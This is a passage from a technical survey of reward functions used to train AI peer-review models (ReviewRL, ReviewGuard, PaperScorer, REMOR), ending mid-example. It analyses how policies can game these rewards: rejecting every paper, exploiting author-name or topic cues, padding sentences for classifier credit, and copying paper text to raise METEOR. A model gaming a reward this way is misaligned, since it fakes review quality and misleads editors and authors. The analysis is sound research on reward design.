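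The estimate of $V$ also serves as a baseline for the MSE column, since giving every paper the average rating would produce an MSE of $V$. DeepReviewer-7B and CycleReviewer-8B have MSEs above 3.2, even though their rankings contain real information and a constant rating contains none. ReviewRL's MSE is somewhat below 3.2, but its correlation is much stronger evidence that it can tell papers apart.

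The choice of test papers probably helped ReviewRL too. Zeng and colleagues picked papers whose average ratings were spread roughly evenly over the scale, whereas most papers at a real conference are rated near the middle. This is one likely reason why DeepReviewer's error is much larger here than the 1.34 its own developers measured, although they also tested a larger version of the model. The even spread resembles the rebalanced data used to train ReviewRL, while DeepReviewer was trained on a more ordinary mixture, so the comparison of errors favours ReviewRL. At a real conference, a policy trained on so many extreme papers might give too many extreme ratings.

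DeepReviewer-7B remains ahead of ReviewRL on pairwise direction, 0.639 to 0.579, even though its rank correlation is lower. Ties may explain this. If a model gives two papers the same rating and their human averages differ, the pair counts as wrong, so a model that uses few distinct ratings gets many pairs wrong even if it never rates the weaker paper higher. ReviewRL leads on the concordance index, another measure of ordering, by 0.806 to 0.710. But DeepReviewer-7B's pairwise advantage still matters to an editor choosing between two papers, because a tie doesn't help them decide.

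### How much the reviews improved

Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct score the text of each review from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, four of which are most relevant here. "Without the judge" means a run in which the policy received only the rule-based reward.

| | Analytical depth | Actionable insights | Correctness of claims | Absence of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.92 | 4.03 |
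| ReviewRL before reinforcement learning | 3.99 | 3.97 | 4.18 | 4.15 |
| ReviewRL without the judge | 3.96 | 3.90 | 4.17 | 4.18 |
| ReviewRL, full reward | 4.18 | 4.12 | 4.52 | 4.62 |

The run without the judge is the most informative experiment in the paper. Rewarding only the rating and the layout left analytical depth at 3.96, compared with 3.99 before reinforcement learning, and barely changed the other scores, as expected from a reward that does not depend on what the review argues. With the judge included, depth rose to 4.18.

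The scores support only a weaker version of Zeng and colleagues' claim that a rating reward alone leads to generic reviews. Training with the rule-based reward made the text neither measurably worse nor better than the fine-tuned starting point, and whatever was generic in the fine-tuned reviews remained. But training lasted only fifteen steps, and a longer run might have done more damage.

The policy reasons before it rates, so the rating term could in principle have improved the analysis indirectly, but Llama's scores show no sign of that. Zeng and colleagues don't report rating errors for this run, so we can't tell whether the ratings themselves improved.

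ReviewRL also did not train a policy on the judge reward alone. Its three published conditions show that adding the judge to the rule-based reward improves the text, but they can't show whether the rating term improves the text, has no effect on it or makes it worse. Review A's positive advantage in the invented example suggests that the rating term could make the text worse by reinforcing generic reviews that have accurate ratings. A run with $\gamma = 0$ would test this directly.

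The quality scores also deserve some caution, because a language model assigned them and Zeng and colleagues report no human assessment of the reviews. They used different model families for the reward and the evaluation, which rules out the possibility that the policy simply learned the quirks of the model that grades it. But the evaluation covers much the same qualities as the reward judge's instructions, and two general models may both favor reviews that sound thorough.

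The pattern of gains also leaves room for doubt. The full reward raised all seven scores, but the largest gain over the fine-tuned model was in absence of hallucinations (0.47), compared with 0.19 for analytical depth. Zeng and colleagues note that the scores rise and fall together across systems, and conclude that good reviewing requires several abilities at once. But the seven scores could also be small variations on a single overall rating by Llama, which would make them closer to one measurement than seven.

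Some of the quality of the policy's reviews comes from the search results. When Zeng and colleagues withheld them from the fully trained policy, the score for depth fell from 4.18 to 4.04 and the score for absence of hallucinations fell from 4.62 to 4.35. Both scores still exceed the fine-tuned model's, so reinforcement learning seems to have changed more than the use of retrieved literature.

*ProReviewer* compares its system with a reimplementation of ReviewRL, which reached an average quality score of 0.49 against ProReviewer's 0.57. The reimplementation used ProReviewer's reward functions, so the result does not test ReviewRL's original reward. *ProReviewer* says it reimplemented ReviewRL because the original code is not public, although the conference version of *ReviewRL* by Zeng and colleagues links to a code repository.

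### Ratings that changed after the review

The rating term also has the problem that led Su and colleagues to leave ratings out of their data. Reviewers may change a rating after the authors' rebuttal (their reply to the reviews) without rewriting their criticisms, so the rating may not match the written review.

Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, measured how often ratings change at ICLR, the source of most of ReviewRL's data. OpenReview shows only the latest ratings, so they saved the ratings once when the reviews came out and again after the rebuttals. In 2025, 23% of the ratings rose and 1% fell, and the mean went from 4.78 to 5.15. In 2024, 17% rose and 1% fell.

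Because a paper has several reviewers, one changed rating is enough to move its average. In 2024, the average rating rose for 42% of papers, and the mean across those papers went from 5.31 to 6.01. For a paper with that average increase, a policy that predicted the first-round average exactly would get a rating reward of about 0.78 instead of 1, with $\sigma = 1$. It could get the rest only by predicting the effect of a conversation that it never sees.

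According to *Paper Copilot* (2025), which tracks reviewing at AI conferences, ratings at ICLR 2025 rose clearly for papers later chosen for spotlight or oral presentation but hardly changed for rejected papers. Kargaran and colleagues found that a reviewer's first rating and the other reviewers' ratings were the strongest predictors of a change in rating. Disagreement between reviewers fell by 9 to 10% after the rebuttals. The final average rating therefore reflects the paper, the authors' answers and perhaps some pressure to agree.

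Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, examined 3,006 reviews from EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference whose reviewing system keeps every version of a review. The overall score changed after the rebuttal in 29.7% of them. Most changes were half a point on a five-point scale, but about two thirds of those half-point changes crossed a boundary between recommendations, such as the one between 2.5 and 3.

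Lu then asked four models to predict the reviewer's score from the text of the review. For three of them, the predictions looked more accurate against the later score than against the original score that belonged to the text. Mismatched scores can also change which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B was best on the original scores, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B was best on the later ones. Against the original scores, three of the four models had a larger error than always guessing the most common score.

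Lu lists ReviewRL among the studies that don't specify which version of the paper or which version of the score they used. OpenReview overwrites first ratings, so ReviewRL's training data probably pairs final ICLR ratings with criticisms from the first round.

Using the final rating as the target can make the two parts of ReviewRL's reward conflict. The judge compares the review's text with a reference that draws on first-round criticisms, while the rating term compares its number with an average that may have risen after the authors answered those criticisms. The policy can score well on both by writing a severe review and attaching a rating that its objections don't justify. The final rating would be easier to defend as the better target for a system that only predicted ratings, because the reviewer has read the authors' answers and may have dropped a mistaken objection, so the later number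 may be closer to the paper's real quality.

A similar problem arises if the policy reads a revised manuscript. The reference review may criticize faults that the authors have since fixed, and the judge may consider a review that correctly omits them less complete. Lu reports that first drafts from ICLR 2024 and 2025 may no longer be available, whereas Kargaran and colleagues state that OpenReview keeps archived versions of the submitted files public. *ProReviewer* avoids both mismatches by pairing each initial ICLR submission with its reviews and their initial scores.

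## Predicting acceptance or citations: decision rewards and ReviewGuard

ReviewRL compares the policy's rating with the average rating from a few reviewers. The venue's decision or the paper's later citation count could replace that average. Both are easy to collect, and a program can check a prediction against either one. But a reward based on either would score only a single word or number in the review, so, like the rating-match reward, it would not depend on the criticisms.

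### A reward for the right verdict

Let $d$ be the verdict in the policy's review, accept or reject, and $d^*$ the venue's decision. The decision reward is

$$R_{\text{decision}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d = d^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the venue accepts 30% of papers and the policy answers "reject" with probability $q$, whatever the paper. Its average reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest at $q = 1$, so the policy can earn 0.7 by rejecting every paper without reading it. To earn more, it has to identify papers with a better than even chance of acceptance. Even with the exact acceptance probability of every paper, the policy would maximize its reward by giving the same "reject" answer to a paper with a 45% chance and a paper with no chance.

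Once a policy always rejects, every group has equal rewards, so GRPO can't teach it to do anything else. Groups like this become common well before that point. If each of $G$ reviews has the right verdict with probability $p$, the chance that all the rewards are equal is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

as Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, point out for any reward of 0 or 1. With eight reviews per group, this is under 1% for $p = 0.5$, 43% for $p = 0.9$ and 92% for $p = 0.99$. It is also 43% for $p = 0.1$, so the papers the policy usually gets wrong are among those it learns least from. Bansal and colleagues trained a model to rewrite search queries, and only 6.5% of their groups had any spread in reward under a binary reward, compared with 44% under a graded one.

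A designer could also derive the verdict from the rating, for example by counting anything above 5.5 as acceptance. The venue rejected the invented paper from the first section, so Review A (generic, rating 4) and Review C (a restatement, rating 5) both earn 1, while Review B (finds the real flaw, rating 6) earns 0. The advantages are +0.71 for A and C and −1.41 for B. Lowering Review B's rating to 5 would earn it the full reward, and lowering it further would add nothing.

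Researchers mainly use decision accuracy to evaluate review-writing systems, rather than as a reward. Weng and colleagues report it for CycleReviewer, and Zhu and colleagues report it for DeepReviewer, but both models were trained without a reward. ReviewRL was trained with one, but it doesn't include a verdict. The clearest test of the decision reward comes from a model that writes its reasoning and a verdict but no review.

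### A model trained on verdicts

Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, trained a family of models to predict acceptance from the paper alone. Most of these models learned by fine-tuning, but two learned by GRPO, with the reward

$$0.8 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{verdict correct}] + 0.2 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{format correct}]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. One model read the paper as text and the other mainly as page images. Konan and colleagues balanced their data, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, so a constant verdict in the right format earns 0.6.

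The untrained text model accepted 99.3% of papers. If that rate applied to every paper, all eight samples for a paper would be "accept" about 95% of the time, and the decision term would cancel out. After training, the text model still accepted 93% of ICLR papers and was correct on 56% of them. The image model accepted 73% and was correct on 55%. Fine-tuning the same base models on the same collection of papers gave accuracies of 66% and 68%.

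Konan and colleagues attribute GRPO's weaker performance to the difficulty of learning through long reasoning when the only reward is a single noisy bit. Another likely reason is that GRPO, unlike fine-tuning, can only strengthen verdicts the policy already samples. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, because the fine-tuned models gave verdicts without reasoning.

The models stayed biased towards acceptance during training, which the reward curve alone would not have shown. The reward still rose, partly because a well-formed answer earned 0.2 whatever its verdict.

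### How far the paper determines the verdict

A decision reward can teach a model to use anything in a paper that predicts the decision, including cues unrelated to the paper's quality. Konan and colleagues found several such cues in existing datasets. In one collection from 2022, author names were visible in all the accepted papers but in only 0.6% of the rejected ones, because the accepted papers were final published versions and the rejected ones were anonymous submissions. A policy trained on that collection could earn the decision reward by checking for author names. In the 2024 part of the DeepReview data, traces of source code remained in 79% of accepted papers and 41% of rejected ones.

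Konan and colleagues therefore removed names, affiliations, acknowledgements and code links, and used the latest version from before final publication. They left out ICLR 2024 because only final versions of its accepted papers were available. An image model remained suspiciously accurate on those versions even after the names were removed, apparently because the author block had shifted the layout. The ICLR set has 24,888 papers. A second set of 83,656 papers comes from arXiv, where a paper counts as "rejected" if it uses a conference's template but never appears in that conference's proceedings.

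On ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026, the best model reached 68.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The best general-purpose model, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 65.6%. On the arXiv set, the best model reached 77.5%, although the labels there are less certain.

Konan and colleagues estimate from the disagreement between committees in the NeurIPS experiments that no predictor could exceed about 80% accuracy on balanced data, though they treat this as a rough guide. All the models were most accurate on papers that reviewers rated very low, and PaperScorer also did well on those rated very high. No model did much better than chance on papers in the middle, so a decision reward on those papers is mostly noise.

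Much of the prediction can be done with little understanding of the research. A simple statistical model using only counts, such as the paper's length and number of figure references, reached 61.1% accuracy on ICLR. When Konan and colleagues shrank ten pages into one image, the base model could read only about 30% of the text, but accuracy after training on such images fell by just 2.2 points. They suspect that overall visual presentation helps with the prediction, though they can't separate its effect from that of the text that remained legible.

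In a test at ICLR's real acceptance rate, where 31.3% of papers were accepted, the best model's accuracy was 65.6%. Rejecting every paper would have scored 68.7%. PaperScorer's "accept" verdicts were right only 47% of the time, though it would do better at this rate with a stricter threshold, since its default assumes equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Without balanced data, the plain decision reward can therefore favour a policy that rejects every paper over one that has learned a real but modest signal.

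More accurate verdicts also don't necessarily come with better reviews. Konan and colleagues gave PaperScorer's prediction to Claude Code, an agent that then wrote reviews of 500 ICLR papers. With the prediction, its verdicts' accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.6%, but rejecting every paper in the sample would have been 70% accurate. Another model graded how well the reviews agreed with the human ones, and the average grade rose from 4.28 to 4.33 out of 5. The largest gain, 0.15, was in naming the main weakness. The agent received the prediction as an instruction, so this isn't a test of training.

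### The case for citations

The acceptance decision and the average rating record what a few people thought soon after submission. A model trained to predict either learns their mistakes along with their judgement. Citations come from a much larger group of researchers who found some use for the paper over a longer period. A citation-based reward can also favour disagreement with the reviewers, which a rating-match reward always penalises.

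Reviewers' ratings correlate only weakly with later citations. On 678 papers from ICLR 2025, Konan and colleagues measured a Spearman correlation of about 0.26. PaperScorer's acceptance score did about as well, at 0.25, without using any ratings or citation counts. Some rejected papers become influential. ICLR reviewers gave MMBench, a test for models that handle images and text, an average rating of 5.25, and the conference rejected it. It later appeared at another venue and received 1,618 citations.

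Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, built a reward on this idea. They first fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct on human reviews, which gave what they call the Expert model, and then trained it with GRPO in groups of four. Let $r$ be the rating in the review and $c$ the paper's citation count. The reward is

$$R = 10 - 1.8\,\left|\,r - \min\left(10, \tfrac{c}{5}\right)\right| + 4 \cdot \mathbf{1}[c > 150 \text{ and } r \ge 7]$$

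The term $\min(10, c/5)$ converts citations into a target rating. A paper with 20 citations has a target of 4, and any paper with 50 or more has a target of 10. The reward falls by 1.8 for each point between the rating and the target, and the last term adds 4 when a very highly cited paper receives a high rating.

The bonus creates a jump in the reward. For a paper with 214 citations, a rating of 6.9 gets a reward of $10 - 1.8 \times 3.1 = 4.4$, while a rating of 7 gets $10 - 1.8 \times 3 + 4 = 8.6$. With whole-number ratings, which the training prompt asks for, the reward rises from 2.8 at a rating of 6 to 8.6 at a rating of 7.

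GRPO reduces the effect of this jump because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within the group. If three reviews of that paper give a 6 and one gives a 7, the advantages are −0.58 and +1.73 with or without the bonus. The bonus changes the advantages only when a group contains at least three different rewards. With ratings of 5, 6, 7 and 8, it raises the advantage of the 7 from 0.45 to 0.74 and lowers that of the 8 from 1.34 to 1.20.

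The invented paper has 30 citations and so a target of 6.

| | Rating | Distance from target | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review A (generic) | 4 | 2 | 6.4 | −1.22 |
| Review B (real flaw) | 6 | 0 | 10.0 | +1.22 |
| Review C (restatement) | 5 | 1 | 8.2 | 0 |

These advantages are exactly the reverse of those under the simple distance reward in the first section. The useful review now ranks first, but only because of its rating. A generic review that rated the paper 6 would also earn 10. If researchers had cited the paper 20 times instead of 30, the same two reviews would earn different rewards, 10 for Review A and 6.4 for Review B.

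The training set-up leaves little room for detailed criticism. During fine-tuning, the paper and review together could have at most 2,048 tokens, whereas PaperScorer's text models read up to 24,480. During GRPO, a review could have at most 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, including its final rating. A model that is given only the opening of a paper would rarely be shown how much data the authors used for the baseline.

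### ReviewGuard's results

The main test uses papers that one venue rejected and another later published. Rasool and colleagues found 2,365 of these and used the 1,000 most cited. For these papers, ReviewGuard's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.681 for the Expert model and 0.492 for human ratings. ReviewGuard would also have rescued 10.2% of "high-impact" papers by rating them 7 or more, compared with 4.7% for the Expert model and 1.8% for the human reviewers.

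An editor could not reproduce this test, because choosing the 1,000 most-cited papers requires knowing the citations in advance. The correlation fell to 0.612 on all 2,365 papers. That group still excludes the rejected papers that no one could match to a later publication, over three quarters of the total, and an editor would have to rank those too.

A model can also raise its rescue rate simply by rating every paper higher. ReviewGuard's ratings were on average 0.97 points above the human ones, and they were higher in every citation band, including the lowest. The table shows four of the ten bands, with 100 papers in each.

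| Average citations | Target rating | Human | Expert | ReviewGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 214.0 | 10 | 5.32 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| 27.5 | 5.5 | 5.10 | 5.81 | 6.39 |
| 15.0 | 3.0 | 5.25 | 5.72 | 6.08 |
| 5.8 | 1.2 | 5.06 | 4.98 | 5.37 |

GRPO moved the ratings towards the target in the top band, but away from it in eight of the ten bands. In the bottom band, where the target was 1.2, the ratings rose from 4.98 to 5.37. The average distance from the target, calculated from the band averages, grew from about 3.0 to 3.3 points. The ratings rank papers better than before, but they are not better calibrated to the reward's own scale, contrary to what Rasool and colleagues claim.

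The rise is puzzling because the reward should have pushed most ratings down. Rasool and colleagues report running GRPO on the 5,567 accepted papers in their data. Among the 1,000 most cited of these, the lowest band averages 11.6 citations, so the remaining 82% of accepted papers have 11 or fewer citations and a target of 2.2 or less.

The minimum reward may explain part of this. Rasool and colleagues raise any reward below 1 to 1, which happens when a rating is more than five points from its target. For a paper with five or fewer citations, all ratings from 6 to 10 therefore earn the same reward. The Expert model rates accepted papers about 6.5 on average, so many groups of ratings for rarely cited papers would have had equal rewards, and training on them would not have lowered the ratings. On a highly cited paper, ratings of 6, 7 and 8 earn different rewards, and the policy learns to rate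 higher. Rasool and colleagues argue that the minimum changes nothing because it doesn't apply at the best possible rating, but training starts far from that rating.

Measures that depend only on order avoid the problem of inflated ratings. When Rasool and colleagues ranked the 2,365 papers, the top 40% by ReviewGuard's ratings had a share of all citations about 13.6 percentage points higher than the top 40% by human ratings. This difference is better evidence of a useful signal than the rescue rate. On validation papers, the correlation was 0.279 after fine-tuning alone and 0.461 after training with the reward, which suggests that the reward contributed. With a binary reward for high or low citations, the correlation was only 0.318, which fits the general weakness of binary rewards under GRPO.

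### Figures that do not fit together

Several of the published numbers conflict, which makes the size of the improvement hard to judge. Rasool and colleagues report that mean squared error (MSE) against citations fell from 15.2 for human ratings to 10.4 for ReviewGuard. They scaled citations from 1 to 10, with the most-cited paper at 10. That paper, MMBench, has 1,618 citations, so a paper with the average count of 37 scores about 1.2. The human figure is consistent with this scale, but ReviewGuard's average rating of 6.08 implies an MSE of at least 23, not 10.4, because MSE can't be smaller than the square of the average error.

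The rescue rate has a similar problem. Rasool and colleagues define high-impact papers as the top 12% of the 2,365, with at least 120 citations. That would be 284 papers, but those ranked 101 to 200 by citations average only 46.7, so the number with at least 120 must be far smaller. If the high-impact group is actually 12% of the 1,000 most cited papers, the main comparison is between about 12 rescued papers and 2. Of the ten papers they give as examples of rescued papers, only three have a ReviewGuard rating of 7 or more.

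The comparison with other models is even harder to interpret. ReviewGuard narrowly leads DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, by 0.776 to 0.748. According to the appendix, this comparison used the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers, but elsewhere Rasool and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.427 for ReviewGuard on the same papers, which would put it well behind DeepSeek-R1. The papers for GRPO training were also drawn from the accepted papers, so ReviewGuard may have trained on some of its test papers.

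The human baseline also looks doubtful, though this error may work against ReviewGuard. Average human ratings barely differ across the ten citation bands, and their rank correlation with the bands is only 0.31. Averaging over 100 papers usually removes noise and strengthens a correlation, so 0.492 for single papers seems too high. It is also well above the 0.26 that Konan and colleagues measured, although they used a different selection of papers.

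### Dates and overlap

Rasool and colleagues say they split the papers by submission year, using 2018 to 2022 for training, 2023 for validation and 2024 to 2025 for testing. But they also describe all 2,365 rejected-then-published papers as the test set, and they found those among the rejected papers of the whole dataset. They report fine-tuning on 20,861 papers, which is the size of the entire collection and would leave none for testing. They say they checked the 1,000 main test papers against the training data by title and identifier and found no overlap.

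About 70% of the papers (14,665) come from a collection called DeepReview-HF. If this is the data that Zhu and colleagues built, its papers date from 2024 and 2025, so at most about 30% of the whole dataset can date from 2018 to 2022, not 70%.

Rasool and colleagues also describe the citation periods inconsistently. They collected the counts in December 2025 and report that each covers two years after publication. But a paper that ICLR 2025 rejected and another conference published later that year could not have had two years of citations by December. In their appendix, they instead list periods of one to three years for test papers and three to seven for training papers. If the counts cover different lengths of time, older papers have an advantage, and a model could improve its correlation by recognising when a topic was current.

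Checking for overlap with the training set also doesn't account for what the base model learned in pretraining. Qwen2 dates from 2024, and the papers submitted to ICLR 2024 were public in 2023. If a model was trained on other papers that mention MMBench, it already has evidence of MMBench's influence and doesn't need to predict it. Konan and colleagues chose base models that predate the ICLR 2025 decisions, partly to avoid this problem. They also tested GPT-5.5's memory and found that it recognised many test papers but recalled their decisions no better than chance. A similar test for citations would show how much of ReviewGuard's correlation comes from prediction rather than memory.

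### Popular fields and flawed papers

Rasool and colleagues acknowledge that citations are noisy, that self-citation and bias affect them, and that citation habits differ between subfields. Their reward does not adjust for these differences between subfields. A paper with 15 citations has a target of 3 and one with 50 has a target of 10, even if 15 is exceptional in the first paper's subfield and 50 is ordinary in the second's.

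The easiest way for a policy to increase this reward is therefore to rate papers by topic, since it can recognise a fashionable subject from the title without assessing the work. All ten of the rescued examples concern large language models or models that combine language with images. This may reflect what was influential in 2024, but rating by topic would produce the same pattern. Rasool and colleagues left a comparison with a simple citation predictor for future work, so it is unclear how much their model adds beyond cues such as topic.

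The ReviewGuard paper presents its system as an extra signal for editors to use alongside human judgement, and warns that misuse could encourage authors to chase citations. It sets the thresholds of 50 and 150 citations by rule of thumb and describes a plan to adjust future rewards for field. This would make targets fairer between subfields, but it would not connect them to whether a paper is sound. If 200 later papers cited a study with an unfairly trained baseline, the study's target would still be 10, and a review that found the flaw and lowered its rating because of it would lose reward.

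## REMOR and REM-CTX: counting kinds of sentence and overlap with the paper

Unlike the decision and citation rewards, REMOR's reward scores only the text of the review, not the rating. Eight classifiers label what each sentence is about, and a ninth score measures how much of the paper's wording reappears in the review. Taechoyotin and Acuna trained REMOR-U with equal weights on all nine scores and REMOR-H with weights fitted to human votes. Their later system, REM-CTX, adds rewards for agreeing with supplied notes on the paper's figures and novelty.

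### Eight questions about each sentence

The sentence scores build on *Relationship between journal impact factor and the thoroughness and helpfulness of peer reviews* (Severin, Strinzel and colleagues, 2023), which examined whether prestigious biomedical journals receive better reviews. Two of the researchers answered eight yes-or-no questions about each of 2,000 sentences by hand. The team then trained a small language model, DistilBERT, to answer each question. The last column lists words that were unusually common in sentences with a "yes".

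| Aspect | Does the reviewer... | Typical words |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and methods | comment on the methods? | data, analysis, method |
| Presentation and reporting | comment on the presentation? | text, sentence, figure |
| Results and discussion | comment on the results or their interpretation? | results, findings, discussion |
| Importance and relevance | comment on the paper's importance? | interesting, important, topic |
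| Suggestion and solution | suggest improvements? | please, need, include |
| Example | give examples to support a comment? | line, page, figure |
| Praise | identify strengths? | interesting, good, well |
| Criticism | identify problems? | however, unclear, mistakes |

If a review has $n$ sentences and $n_k$ of them get a "yes" on question $k$, its score for that aspect is $n_k/n$. REMOR's reward is

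$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k \frac{n_k}{n} + w_9 \cdot \text{METEOR}$$

where the $w$ are weights, all equal to 1 for REMOR-U, and METEOR is the overlap score.

One sentence can count for several aspects, as 57% of sentences did in the 10,000 biomedical reviews that Severin and colleagues analysed. With equal weights, the sum of the eight scores is therefore the average number of aspects per sentence. This average was about 1.8 in those reviews, 1.6 in the human ICLR reviews that Taechoyotin and Acuna scored, and 3.8 in REMOR-U's reviews.

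Dividing by the number of sentences stops the policy from raising these scores just by writing more. But a new sentence then raises their sum only if it covers more aspects than the review's average so far. "The authors trained the baseline on less data", the flaw reported in Review B, would probably count as methods and criticism. Suppose a review has nine other sentences that cover four aspects each. Its average is 4.0 without the sentence about the flaw and 3.8 with it, so the policy would score higher by leaving the flaw out.

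The policy could also keep the flaw and add to the sentence: "This interesting paper needs to explain in Section 4 why the authors trained the baseline on less data." That might also count as praise, suggestion, presentation and example, bringing the total to six aspects. The added words would fit around almost any remark, and most of the reward now comes from them.

REMOR-U wrote sentences of this kind. In one sample review, it wrote in a single sentence that the theoretical results in a section were interesting but hard to parse because some terms lacked explanations.

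The eight questions don't cover whether a remark is true, important or specific to the paper. "The experiments are insufficient" can count as methods and criticism, just like the remark about the baseline. If Review B wrongly said that the baseline had "more" data, its scores would probably stay the same. A policy may be rewarded more reliably for the generic remark, because "insufficient" is one of the words that mark criticism. The remark about the baseline contains no such word, so the classifier would have to infer from context that unequal training data is a problem.

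Criticism was also the aspect that Severin and colleagues' classifiers recognised least accurately, with an F1 score of 0.57. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses.) Elsewhere they report an F1 of at least 0.68 for detecting each of the eight aspects, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.57 for criticism.

Such errors did little harm in the original study because it compared large groups of reviews, and the predicted share of sentences for each aspect came within about 3 percentage points of the hand coding. A reward, however, scores one review at a time, and training makes sentences wrongly marked "yes" more likely, along with those correctly marked "yes". Severin and colleagues also left out physics and mathematics reviews because sentences full of formulas were hard to categorise, and reviews of machine learning papers contain formulas too.

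### METEOR and the length of a review

The overlap score is METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed to compare a machine translation with a human translation of the same text. REMOR uses it to compare the review with the paper, whereas some other systems measure similarity to a human review. Taechoyotin and Acuna call the result "relevance".

METEOR first pairs words in the two texts. Two words can match if they are identical, share a stem or are synonyms, and each word can be used only once. Let $m$ be the number of matched words, $a$ the length of the review and $b$ the length of the paper. Precision is $P = m/a$, the share of the review's words that match, and recall is $R = m/b$, the share of the paper's words that match. The two are combined with most of the weight on recall:

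$$F = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P} = \frac{10m}{a + 9b}$$

A penalty then lowers the score when the matches are scattered. If the matched words form $k$ unbroken runs that appear in the same order in both texts, then

$$\text{METEOR} = F \cdot \left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^3\right)$$

Isolated matches lose half of the score, while long copied phrases lose almost nothing.

The emphasis on recall makes sense for translations, which should cover everything in the original. But a review is much shorter than the paper, so its recall is low and grows with almost every added word. The table assumes an 8,000-word paper, reviews in which 70% of the words match, and runs of two words on average.

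| Length of the review | METEOR |
|---|---|
| 300 words | 0.03 |
| 600 words | 0.05 |
| 1,200 words | 0.11 |
| 2,400 words | 0.21 |

Doubling the length nearly doubles the score. Adding text raises $F$ whenever the share of added words that match is above $F/10$. At a score of 0.05, this means more than one added word in 200 must match. Almost any English text meets this condition, since "the" and "of" appear hundreds of times in a typical paper. Repeating text in a review can also raise its score, as long as the paper contains further copies of the same words.

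The score has little to do with relevance in the ordinary sense. Review B's remark about the baseline is highly relevant, but it adds at most eight words to the overlap. Taechoyotin and Acuna acknowledge part of the problem, noting that a perfect METEOR score would require an excessively long review containing everything in the manuscript. Even for translations, the score's correlation with human judgement of individual passages was modest, at 0.35 for Arabic and 0.33 for Chinese.

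### Weights from 130 votes

To find out which aspects people value, Taechoyotin and Acuna reused votes from *MAMORX* (Taechoyotin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which had compared human reviews with reviews from several automated systems. One of these was the paper's own system, also called MAMORX, which uses cooperating agents to examine a manuscript's text, figures and related literature. According to a poster by Taechoyotin and colleagues, 13 graduate students made 140 judgements about reviews of 30 papers.

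Taechoyotin and Acuna fitted weights to 130 of these votes with a version of the Bradley–Terry model. The standard model gives each review a score $s$, here the weighted sum of its nine measurements, and assumes that review $a$ beats review $b$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a} + e^{s_b}}$$

Fitting means choosing the weights that best predict the votes. Their version adds ties as a third possible outcome and forbids negative weights. They then scaled the weights to add up to 9 and gave every aspect at least a token weight:

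| Score | Weight |
|---|---|
| METEOR | 8.67 |
| Suggestion and solution | 0.16 |
| Importance and relevance | 0.11 |
| Each of the other six, including criticism | 0.01 |

The weights predicted the outcome of votes held out from the fitting with an F1 of 0.55, or 0.57 after the last adjustment. This was the best result among the methods tested, but the weights still predicted many votes wrongly.

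METEOR's weight is large partly because its values are small. Human reviews score about 0.03 on METEOR, whereas an aspect score can range from 0 to 1, so METEOR needs a larger weight to have much effect. But even in a scaled version of the fit, METEOR's weight was about eight times that of suggestions.

A gain of 0.02 in METEOR adds 0.173 to the human-aligned reward, while going from no suggestions to a suggestion in every sentence adds only 0.16. In the example of a 300-word review of an 8,000-word paper, copying about 140 words from the paper would add more reward than all those suggestions. Going from no criticism to criticism in every sentence adds 0.01, which the policy could also get by copying about nine words.

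The votes do not show that readers value overlap with the paper for its own sake. On papers from the two conferences used in the contest, MAMORX's reviews had an average METEOR of 0.067, compared with 0.029 for human reviews. MAMORX also won most of its contests. An earlier version of the *MAMORX* abstract estimates that it beat human reviews 93% of the time, while the published version mentions only a high win rate. Voters may have preferred MAMORX's reviews for their comments on figures, their comparisons with other papers or their length. Any feature that set these reviews apart, including their higher METEOR, would have predicted the votes. Training on the fitted weights then rewards METEOR directly, whether or not the reviews also gain what voters liked.

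### Whether voters disliked criticism

Taechoyotin and Acuna were struck by the low weight for criticism, since guides to reviewing encourage criticism. They believe people see it as a net negative, and cite research on politeness in signed reviews. They think voters favoured remarks on importance because voters expect a review to assess novelty and impact, and favoured overlap with the paper because it shows that comments relate directly to the work. They conclude that human preferences can differ significantly from the principles of good peer review.

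This may be true of the 13 students, but the weight for criticism depends heavily on the fitting method. The table gives the weights before scaling for three of the methods, so weights can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Criticism | Suggestions | Importance | METEOR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | −0.20 | 0.54 | −0.14 | 1.21 | 0.43 |
| Version with ties, no negative weights | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 19.09 | 0.55 |
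| Each vote as a constraint on the weights | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 2.27 | 0.36 |

The third method, fitted to the same votes, gives criticism the second-highest weight of all nine scores. It predicts held-out votes worse than the chosen version, so the choice is defensible, but 130 votes are too few to settle whether people like criticism. The weight for importance also changes sign between the first two rows. Only the high weight for METEOR and, to a lesser extent, the positive weight for suggestions appear in all three methods.

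The contest could also have made criticism look unpopular. Human reviews contained about three times as much criticism as MAMORX's reviews (0.161 to 0.054). If the human reviews lost because they were shorter or less organised, the fit would still give criticism a lower weight.

### Review C wins

Review A, one of the three invented reviews, makes generic remarks, Review B reports the real flaw in the baseline, and Review C restates the paper at length. Suppose that A and B each have 300 words and C has 1,200, and that the classifiers give these scores:

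| | Suggestions | Importance | Other six, added | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| Review B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| Review C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

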